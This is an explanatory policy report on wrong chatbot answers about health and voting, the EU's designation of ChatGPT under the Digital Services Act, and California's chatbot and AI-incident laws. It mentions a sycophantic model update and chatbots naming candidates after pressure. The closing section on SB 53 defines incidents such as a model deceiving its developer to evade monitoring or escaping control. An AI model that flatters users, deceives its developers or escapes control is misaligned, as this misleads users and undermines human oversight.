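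The forced choice among four levels is a more serious limitation. In an ordinary conversation, ChatGPT might advise seeing a doctor tomorrow but going to the hospital at once if breathing gets harder, which is safer than only advising a visit tomorrow. Another reviewer argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call 911 than to consult a chatbot. That is probably right for a stroke, but people tend to hesitate and look for advice when an asthma attack worsens over several hours.

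### Results for newer models

ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5-mini when the researchers tested it, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.5 Instant, available to all free users, had become better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care, and that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on the company's test of difficult health tasks. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the Oxford experiment gives reason to doubt that higher scores mean users make better decisions.

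An outside test published in November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, examined answers to patients' questions about breathing problems.

| Model | High-risk responses that recommended too little urgency |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) |

The two tests used different products and different cases, so we can't conclude that ChatGPT's error rate fell from 52% to 8% in ten months. The 8% figure for ChatGPT-5.5 is based on only 50 responses, and the true rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The result suggests that newer models still make this mistake and that the choice of chatbot matters.

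### The October 2026 test of voting answers

Voting rules are in some ways easier than medicine, because there is usually one correct deadline and an election office publishes it. But the rules differ among states and sometimes among counties, and they change between elections, so a model that relies on old web pages can easily be wrong.

Before the American midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and two AI features of Google's search engine. Researchers at the consulting firm Dewey asked common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, covering 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were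 wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each of the seven products supplied the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The products refused, returned an error message or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

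McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported the findings for NPR on November 2, the day before the election. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's developer and web versions and found similar results. Neither side has made enough detail public to settle the disagreement.

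OpenAI's reply was to a different test, in which NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All refused at first, but four listed candidates after further prompting, including being told that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI said this experiment was designed to produce a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This objection to NPR's test is reasonable, but it does not apply to plain questions taken from Google searches, which ChatGPT got wrong one time in ten.

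Other tests produced different error rates because they set different standards. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. The States United Democracy Center found that chatbots had become more accurate but often failed to direct voters to official sources. In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave chatbots the harder task of making guides for addresses in every American county. The chatbots did not name the congressional district in 48% of cases, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

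### From an error rate to people harmed

A high error rate alone does not show how many people are harmed. Multiplying 300 million weekly health users by 52% would be meaningless, because most of them are not describing an emergency. An estimate requires a series of assumptions. The first figure below is OpenAI's, and the 8% error rate comes from the test on breathing problems. The other numbers are invented.

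| Step | Assumption | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ask ChatGPT about health | One question each | 300 million |
| Describe a possible emergency | 1% of those who ask | 3 million |
| Receive advice to wait | 8% of those answers | 240,000 |
| Put off care they would otherwise have sought | 10% of those told to wait | 24,000 |
| Suffer serious harm from the delay | 2% of those who put off care | 480 |

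If all four percentages were half as large, the total would be 30 people a week. If all were twice as large, it would be 7,680. Testing chatbots can reduce the uncertainty only in the third step. Estimating the second requires data that the company holds, and estimating the last two requires following people after the conversation ends. Researchers have put most of their effort into measuring how often the answers are wrong, but what people do with those answers is at least as uncertain.

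### What people would otherwise have used

Much of the argument about chatbot advice depends on the phrase "would otherwise have sought" in the fourth row of the table. A chatbot that is wrong 8% of the time does harm if it replaces a good doctor, but it may do good if it replaces a guess.

The same arithmetic applies to benefits. Of the 3 million people with a possible emergency, 2.76 million would receive correct advice. If 1% of them would otherwise have stayed at home, and going to the hospital spares 2% of those people serious harm, ChatGPT would prevent 552 cases of serious harm a week and cause 480. If only 0.5% would have stayed at home, it would prevent 276 cases, fewer than it would cause. Both totals grow with the number of users, so the number of users alone does not determine whether the product helps or hurts on balance.

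The Oxford experiment is the best direct evidence on this question, and in it people with a search engine or the NHS website did as well as chatbot users or better. But it tested models from 2024, and other comparisons are less favorable to the older tools. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, which used the cases of 37 emergency patients in 2023, GPT-4 gave unsafe advice for eight patients, WebMD's symptom checker for seven, and Ada, a competing symptom checker, for five. Those three results were too close to rank, but GPT-3.5 gave unsafe advice for 15. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, from November 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies straight to the hospital, while the NHS's own online symptom checker sent four. Five cases are too few to show that the chatbots are better.

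Many people who ask a chatbot a health question have no other advice available at that moment. According to Sacra's *OpenAI Isolates Health Chats*, OpenAI found that many health conversations take place outside clinic hours. A control group with time to search the NHS website does not represent someone awake at 3 a.m. deciding whether to wait until morning. When people can reach a clinician, the chatbot has to be compared with the clinician instead. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the real test is performance in actual triage, where human clinicians still do better.

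The political scientist Yamil Velez made a similar argument about elections to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said that most voters will not spend hours in a county clerk's office, and that he would have recommended an internet search a year earlier, but chatbots were becoming more accurate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time and did better than search engines.

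This defense is weaker for a registration deadline than for a foreign rumor, because a free official source has the correct date and a chatbot could link to it instead of answering from memory. Claude's rate of one in three also compares poorly with the rates of the other chatbots, which answered the same questions and were just as easy to reach. Chatbots are also getting harder to compare with ordinary search, since Google now places AI answers in its search results.

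Even if a chatbot does more good than harm, a company has reason to fix the errors it can. In the example above, halving the rate of wrong answers would prevent 240 cases of serious harm a week without taking the chatbot away from anyone it helps.

### Why these errors rarely become incidents

OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days, and X restricted Grok's image tools within two weeks. Wrong answers about health and voting seldom prompt a similar response, even when they may affect more people.

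Ordinary errors in health and voting answers are hard to detect, partly because automated filters don't flag them. A classifier can look for talk of suicide or weapons, but a wrong voting deadline looks just like a right one. To catch the error, the system would need the correct date, which the chatbot could then have given. User ratings are little help either, because people rate an answer when they read it, before they have missed the deadline or become sicker.

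Complaints are also rare, because few people learn that the chatbot was at fault. A voter turned away at the polls may blame the state, and a patient who waited too long to get care may blame the illness. A family that suspects the chatbot has to find the conversation and then, like the Raines, prove that it caused the harm.

Finally, there is no single event to respond to. The 480 people in the example would be spread across many hospitals and countries, and next week's total would be about the same. Monitoring systems that look for sudden changes would miss a steady error rate, however high. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), an early test of chatbots' voting answers, warned of this kind of harm, in which "hundreds of small mistakes" could wear down the truth and lead frustrated voters to give up.

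Companies could find these errors fairly cheaply because common errors, unlike rare ones, do not require enormous tests. Checking about 2,100 randomly chosen answers would measure a 6% error rate to within one percentage point. For voting, a company could ask its chatbot about every state's deadlines each week and compare the answers with the official dates. Checking medical answers costs more because it requires expert judgment, and the Oxford results suggest that some tests should involve real people.

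*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring so that the public and policymakers can see how AI affects politics. Continuous monitoring matters largely because errors need to be found before voting deadlines pass. Gardner published the October results eight days before the election, when registration had already closed in many states. Microsoft's improvements to Copilot could help later voters, but not someone who had received a wrong deadline in September and missed the real one. A company that found such an error in time could search its records for the wrong date and send a correction to the users who had received it.

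## The European Union's designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this category, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The designation depends on size and does not imply that OpenAI did anything wrong. A search service qualifies once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function.

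OpenAI must now look for harms, such as wrong answers about voting and damage to users' mental health, before they become scandals. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives it until January 2027 to comply, although some press accounts give the end of December.

### How the EU counts users

Online search engines must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Under the DSA, a user is anyone who submits a query and sees indexed information in response. OpenAI's figures cover only ChatGPT's search function, so they leave out people whose conversations never involve a web search.

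| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

Search Engine Land reported the first figure, which was nearly four times the one before it. The latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. If growth between the first two periods was steady, the six-month average passed the threshold of 45 million in mid-April 2025. OpenAI first reported a figure above that threshold in October, and the Commission took another ten months to act. The stricter duties begin about 20 months after ChatGPT qualified. A product that can triple its audience in six months can therefore become very large long before these duties apply.

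The companies supply these numbers, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method (PPC Land, 2026). The uncertainty hardly matters for ChatGPT, because OpenAI would have had to overcount its users by a factor of 3.5 to change the result. The gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day, reported 46.6 million users, so an overcount of 4% could have changed the result. The pornography site Stripchat asked EU judges to annul its 2023 designation, arguing that newer data showed it had never qualified (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*).

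### Whether a service that writes answers is a search engine

Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission began assessing ChatGPT in October 2025, and that a spokesperson said such decisions had to be made case by case. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* attributes the delay mainly to a dispute over what kind of service ChatGPT is. EU lawmakers adopted the DSA in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and wrote it for "intermediary services", which carry, store or help people find content that others have made.

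The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and returns related information "in any format". The phrase "in any format" helps the Commission's case because it covers written summaries as well as lists of links. ChatGPT can search the live web without the user asking it to, and it links to its sources. Google and Bing, the only search engines designated earlier, now also include AI-written answers in their results.

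Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) added in *Between search and platform* that the EU's separate AI Act anticipates this case in an explanatory passage, which describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into a single answer. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also argued for judging a service by its function, but noted that no court had yet applied the DSA's definition to generative AI.

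The main objection is that ChatGPT may not be an "intermediary". Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, writes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that an intermediary is supposed to be essentially neutral toward content and have no editorial responsibility for it. A conventional search engine ranks pages that other people wrote, whereas ChatGPT composes most of its output. Summarizing three news articles is still close to search, but advising someone on whether to leave a spouse is much further from it, even if the model looks something up first.

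The European Commission has published only two sentences on why ChatGPT counts as a search engine. It says ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". The full decision was still unpublished on September 3, according to Tobias Mast, a legal scholar quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026). Mast considers the classification reasonable but expects some of the rules to fit chatbots badly.

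OpenAI did not contest the designation, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. The company told The Irish Times that it was preparing to meet the requirements (*ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged their designations in court, but no challenge by OpenAI had become public by early December 2026.

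#### The alternative of calling it a platform

The Commission could instead have classified ChatGPT as an online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have helped OpenAI. Platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, and applying that rule to a chatbot would imply that the model's replies are somebody else's content. But the protection might have been limited, because the EU's exemption covers information that users provide, and OpenAI would still have had to persuade a court that a reply written by its model counts as such.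 The company has a similar difficulty with Section 230 in the United States.

Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT both a search engine and a platform, partly because users can publish customized versions of it, called GPTs. They also argue that it is a hosting service, because it stores what users type. If they are right, it is also subject to Article 18 of the DSA, which requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely. OpenAI would then already have much the same duty in Europe that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want an American court to recognize. The duty begins only when a company becomes aware of the information, and the DSA forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users.

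### Conversations without a web search

According to a figure cited by Lorente and Gardhouse, ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. If the designation covers only those queries, it excludes more than half of what people ask, probably including most of the conversations that have led to lawsuits. Such a rule might not have covered Adam Raine's months of messages about suicide.

According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and conversation functions are one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps. OpenAI treats them as two, listing "ChatGPT Search" and "ChatGPT" separately in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The Commission's announcement refers simply to "ChatGPT", which doesn't settle the question.

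Stan, relaying a Politico report, describes the designation as narrow. A request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its private messaging. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function, because the DSA also requires companies to assess "related systems".

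| Reading of the designation | Voting deadline found by a web search | Voting deadline given from memory | Long conversation about suicide with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search function only | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Search and related systems | Covered | Covered if chat is a related system | Covered if chat is a related system |
| Whole service | Covered | Covered | Covered |

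Lorente and Gardhouse argue for the widest reading. They say that training compresses much of the internet into a model, so an answer from memory meets the same need as a search. This reading stretches the definition, because a model answering from memory does not search any websites, and a well-read person could give the same answer. It also fits poorly with the rule for counting users, which refers to indexed information.

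The narrowest reading also has strange results, because two people could ask the same question and only one would be protected, depending on whether ChatGPT ran a search. OpenAI could reduce its obligations by having ChatGPT search less often, which would probably make answers about voting deadlines worse.

The middle reading is the most workable. The same model writes search answers and replies in private conversations, so a fault such as the flattery of April 2025 would affect both. An assessment of the search function would therefore be incomplete if it ignored the model's general behaviour. The Commission has also claimed powers to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and "any related system", so it can at least ask for evidence of that behaviour. OpenAI could still dispute in court whether a particular harm in a long private conversation stems from a search engine.

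### What OpenAI must do

OpenAI must identify and assess the "systemic risks" that come from ChatGPT's design, functioning or use in the EU. Under the DSA, these include illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public security, and harm to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being. The company must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

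This extra assessment may be hard to apply to a product whose model changes every few months. If a company decides for itself which changes are critical, it will probably skip the assessment for the updates whose dangers it has failed to foresee. OpenAI, for example, had expected its sycophantic update of April 2025 to be subtle. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating every replacement of the default model as critical, but this would slow releases, including those that fix safety faults.

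When OpenAI identifies a risk, it must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it, but the DSA leaves the choice of measures largely to the company. To reduce wrong answers about voting, OpenAI could link to election offices or check deadlines against official data. For mental health, Bassini suggests the Commission could require emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger.

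OpenAI must set up a compliance department that is independent of its other operations. An independent auditor must also check the company's compliance every year, but OpenAI chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors can see internal records that outsiders can't, so they could test how many people in distress OpenAI's classifiers miss. But they could instead confirm only that OpenAI followed its own procedures.

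Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. For OpenAI, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because the company's EU headquarters is in Dublin. Another rule gives a wider group of researchers access to data that is public on a service. This is useful on a social network, where anyone can see the posts, but ChatGPT's conversations are private. Approved access therefore matters more for studying ChatGPT, but it has started slowly elsewhere. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests the regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

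OpenAI will also have to publish reports on its content moderation twice a year. It already published such data for 2025, when it received no orders under the DSA from EU governments to remove illegal content or provide information. Counts of removed material are of little use for assessing a chatbot that gives bad advice, since there may be nothing to remove.

The risk assessments and audits should be more informative, but they appear late. The first companies under these rules published theirs in November 2024, about 15 months after their duties began. On the same schedule, OpenAI would publish its first assessment in spring 2028, with confidential parts left out. The assessments may also omit the most important risk, as X's reports did by not mentioning Grok.

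#### Advertising and personalization

OpenAI began showing ads in the EU a week before the designation, and it will have to keep a public archive of them. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products might be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include these hints, which would show whether a company can ask for its ads to appear when somebody describes symptoms or a failing marriage. OpenAI might reply that the disclosure rule doesn't apply because a hint selects a topic, not a group of people.

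A designated service that recommends content must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling its users. Switching off ChatGPT's memory might meet this requirement, but people can reveal their health, job and politics within a single conversation, and the chatbot uses all of that information. A version that ignored earlier messages would not profile anyone, but it could barely hold a conversation.

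#### Fines and how long they take

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, which would put its maximum fine at about $1.4 billion. The fines so far have been smaller, at €120 million for X, €200 million for the shopping site Temu and €550 million for Temu's competitor AliExpress.

Temu's case is the closest guide to how the risk duties work in practice, because the Commission fined the company for failing to assess the risks of illegal products on its site. The fine came two years after Temu's designation. If a case against OpenAI took as long, it would end in August 2028, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model at issue several times. The Commission's best chance to prevent harm is to examine the first assessment closely when it arrives.

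### What an assessment of mental well-being would need

The DSA lists harm to mental well-being as a risk but does not specify how to measure it, and there is little guidance for chatbots. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of user distress would be a starting point, but an assessor would also need the recall and false positive rate of the system that produced them.

The estimates would have to be broken down by language. The EU has 24 official languages, and a classifier may work well in English and poorly in Estonian. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users in the EU, 1% of them write in one small language, and OpenAI's rate of 0.15% for suicidal planning applies. Each week, 1,500 people writing in that language would be at risk. If the classifier caught 60% of them and 90% of at-risk users writing in other languages, it would miss 600 people in the small language, but a single European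 average would hide this because overall recall would still be 89.7%.

An assessor would also need to know how often ChatGPT fails in real conversations, including those that last for weeks, not just its test scores. The assessment should cover dependence and delusions as well as suicide, and include reports from users' relatives.

Because the law concerns risks that come from the service, OpenAI would also have to estimate how much ChatGPT adds to people's distress or relieves it. It could compare users who get a new model early with those who get it later, and run similar comparisons for memory, the chatbot's personality and reminders to take a break. If the company still judges features by how many people return, the assessment should report whether those features also increase dependence.

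Each safeguard needs its own measure of success, such as the share of all teenagers' crises that lead to a parental alert. The assessment should also specify the level of harm at which OpenAI would withdraw a model, because a company that sets the limit after seeing the data can always decide the harm was acceptable.

All this requires OpenAI to examine some of the most private things people write. EU data protection law gives special protection to health information, which includes labels such as "possible suicidal planning". OpenAI could limit the intrusion by using small, anonymized samples.

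### Reporting serious incidents under the AI Act

The DSA's yearly assessments suit harms that continue at a steady rate, while the EU relies on the AI Act for single, severe events. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the two laws do not fit together neatly.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible fixes without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. Models fall into this category because of their capability, and the law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that leading chatbots' models exceed. The Commission can also designate models below that level, and may consider the number of users among other factors.

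A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that sets deadlines for the first report of such an incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

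| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Whether a company must report a death like Adam Raine's depends on the meaning of "indirectly leads to". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and a company that takes the same view of every suicide could conclude that it has nothing to report. But if companies had to report every death that followed a relevant conversation, the AI Office would receive many reports about people whom the chatbot had not harmed, since more than a million users show suicidal planning each week. Companies also rarely learn that a user has died. A sensible middle course would be for companies to report a death when a family, a court or a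 journalist presents evidence that the chatbot's replies encouraged it, without waiting for proof of cause.

The AI Act does not require the company or the AI Office to publish these reports. The reports can help regulators notice a pattern across several companies, but outsiders cannot calculate a rate of harm from them.

### China's much lower thresholds

China has also proposed basing safety requirements on the number of users, with a far lower threshold. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, a provider would have to carry out a security assessment and submit it to provincial authorities once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

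China's threshold for companion apps, 100,000 monthly users, is 1/450 of the EU's threshold. The difference is even greater as a share of population, since China's threshold equals about 0.007% of its people and the EU's equals 10%.

User numbers were also only one of the draft's triggers for an assessment. A provider had to do one when it launched a human-like service or made major changes to it, whatever its size. This avoids the delay in the European system, where a fast-growing chatbot can spend more than a year above the user threshold before the stricter duties begin.

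The draft was more specific than the DSA about what a service must do. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. A service as large as ChatGPT would need enough staff to join thousands of conversations at any moment. The draft also treated political control as part of safety, banning content that endangers national security or spreads rumors. The thresholds for reminders and human intervention could be useful elsewhere without the restrictions on speech.

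### Whether user numbers are a good trigger

The simplest argument for a threshold is that, at a given rate of harm, a service with more users harms more people. Regulators have few staff and can protect more people by examining one company with 185 million European users than a hundred companies with 100,000 each. Size is also easier to establish than danger, because a regulator that had to prove a chatbot was dangerous before demanding any data would often need that data to prove it.

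Large companies can also afford the work. Verfassungsblog cites an estimate that compliance costs one very large platform €260 million a year, and a lower estimate of $150 million from an industry group's research center. Spread over ChatGPT's EU search users, €260 million is about €1.40 per person. For an app with 3 million users, the same bill would be about €87 per person, and the app would probably close or leave Europe. According to a study that Verfassungsblog describes, the EU's data protection law, which applies to companies of every size, reduced profits by 12.1% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones. This evidence favors exempting small companies from expensive duties.

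One objection to the EU's user threshold is that small services can be much more dangerous per user. In Liao and colleagues' test with simulated people in a suicidal crisis, the companionship app Replika did far worse than GPT-5.5. Suppose a service with 150 million users seriously harms one in 100,000 each year, and a companion app with 3 million users harms one in 1,000. The large service would harm 1,500 people a year and the small one 3,000, but only the large one exceeds the threshold.

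Strict rules for large services may also send some people to less safe ones, as what OpenAI has said about the Tumbler Ridge attacker suggests. If many high-risk users leave, harm on the large service will fall and the official assessment will show a success, while total harm falls by less or rises.

These arguments support a size threshold for some duties but not others. Yearly audits, data access for researchers and public archives are expensive and work best where there are many users to study, so a threshold makes sense for them. But it costs little to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide or pretending to be human, or to have it give a helpline number, so a company with 10,000 users can reasonably be expected to do these things from its first day.

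The EU's system follows this pattern only in part. Search engines and platforms with fewer than 45 million users still have some general duties, but the DSA may not cover a companion app of any size if it neither searches the web nor lets people publish anything. Lowering the threshold would not change this, because the obstacle is the type of service. California's law on companion chatbots applies according to what the product does, with no minimum number of users.

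## California's laws on companion chatbots and on reporting AI incidents

Two of California's AI laws impose duties that do not depend on the number of users, unlike the EU's strictest duties for search services. SB 243 applies to companion chatbots based on what they can do. SB 53 applies to the most capable AI models based on the computing power used to train them, with extra duties for developers with high revenue. Both took effect on January 1, 2026. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a third law, SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors from 2027. Together, the three laws would not require a company to tell the state promptly about a sycophantic update or a user's suicide.

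### Which chatbots count as companions

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. The bill's duties fall on operators, meaning anyone who makes a platform with such chatbots available to a user in California, so an app with 100 users there has the same duties as one with ten million.

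The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity, internal research or technical help. It also exempts video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, and stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain relationships. ChatGPT doesn't fit any of these exemptions well, because people use it for much more than work.

Most commentators expect the law to reach general chatbots. CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as an example in describing the bill's requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) states that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots because many general systems use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained to the committee that the definition covers general-purpose systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's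 *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, however, warns that companies may remain unsure which general products the law covers.

ChatGPT with its memory switched on clearly seems to fit the definition. Some people who protested the retirement of GPT-4o called it a companion, which is evidence that it could meet social needs. The case is weaker when someone uses ChatGPT without logging in, because the chatbot then has little it can use to sustain a relationship.

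### What SB 243 requires

An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol. It must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

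When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. These duties don't apply if the operator doesn't know the user's age, and it has to remind a teenager only once during a four-hour conversation.

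Starting on July 1, 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The state might not learn of a referral made in January 2027 until July 2028. The office will post the data online.

The referral count will be hard to interpret. Suppose every flag led to a referral in the earlier example, where the classifier raised 11,410 flags among a million users. If the company cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% while still referring just as many people in danger, the count would fall by 79%, to about 2,420.

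The report also does not include the number of users who express suicidal thoughts, although SB 243 requires operators to measure suicidal thinking with "evidence-based methods". A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft that would have required data on how often suicidal thoughts came up, along with regular outside audits. The bill passed without either requirement. ArcaMax reported that child safety groups, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their support over what they called "industry-friendly exemptions".

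Anyone who proves that a violation injured them can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A family like the Raines would have to show not only that ChatGPT gave dangerous replies, but also that OpenAI had no adequate protocol, or did not maintain one, and that this failure led to the harm.

### The stricter rules for minors from 2027

SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. His parents are suing OpenAI, which supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

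SB 1119 requires an operator to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so it can no longer avoid its duties by not knowing who is a child. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that apps will mostly determine age by receiving a signal from the phone or computer. When someone uses a browser and there is no signal, the company will need another method, and the state's proposed rules reject simply asking users their age.

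If a company allows minors, it must apply these default settings, which only a parent can change:

- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions from age 16
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day with that company's chatbots

Adam was allegedly using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day, so the two-hour daily limit would have cut his use by about half. But the limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager could switch to another company's chatbot after two hours. Users aged 16 and 17 can also continue saved conversations if the company does not use them to build a lasting profile. A 16-year-old could return to the same conversation every evening for months, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations.

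Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, or using excessive flattery. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, they must assess its risks to children and reduce them.

Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child an easy way to connect directly with a crisis line, or do both. Lecher wrote that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law lets a company offer only the crisis line at that point.

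The law's timing also appears to leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, but most of the new duties don't begin until July 1. Until then, California's companion chatbot laws as written would require neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

### What SB 53 counts as an incident

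SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds:

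- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their theft or alteration, leading to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human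 did it.

The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must produce an anonymized summary every year from 2027.

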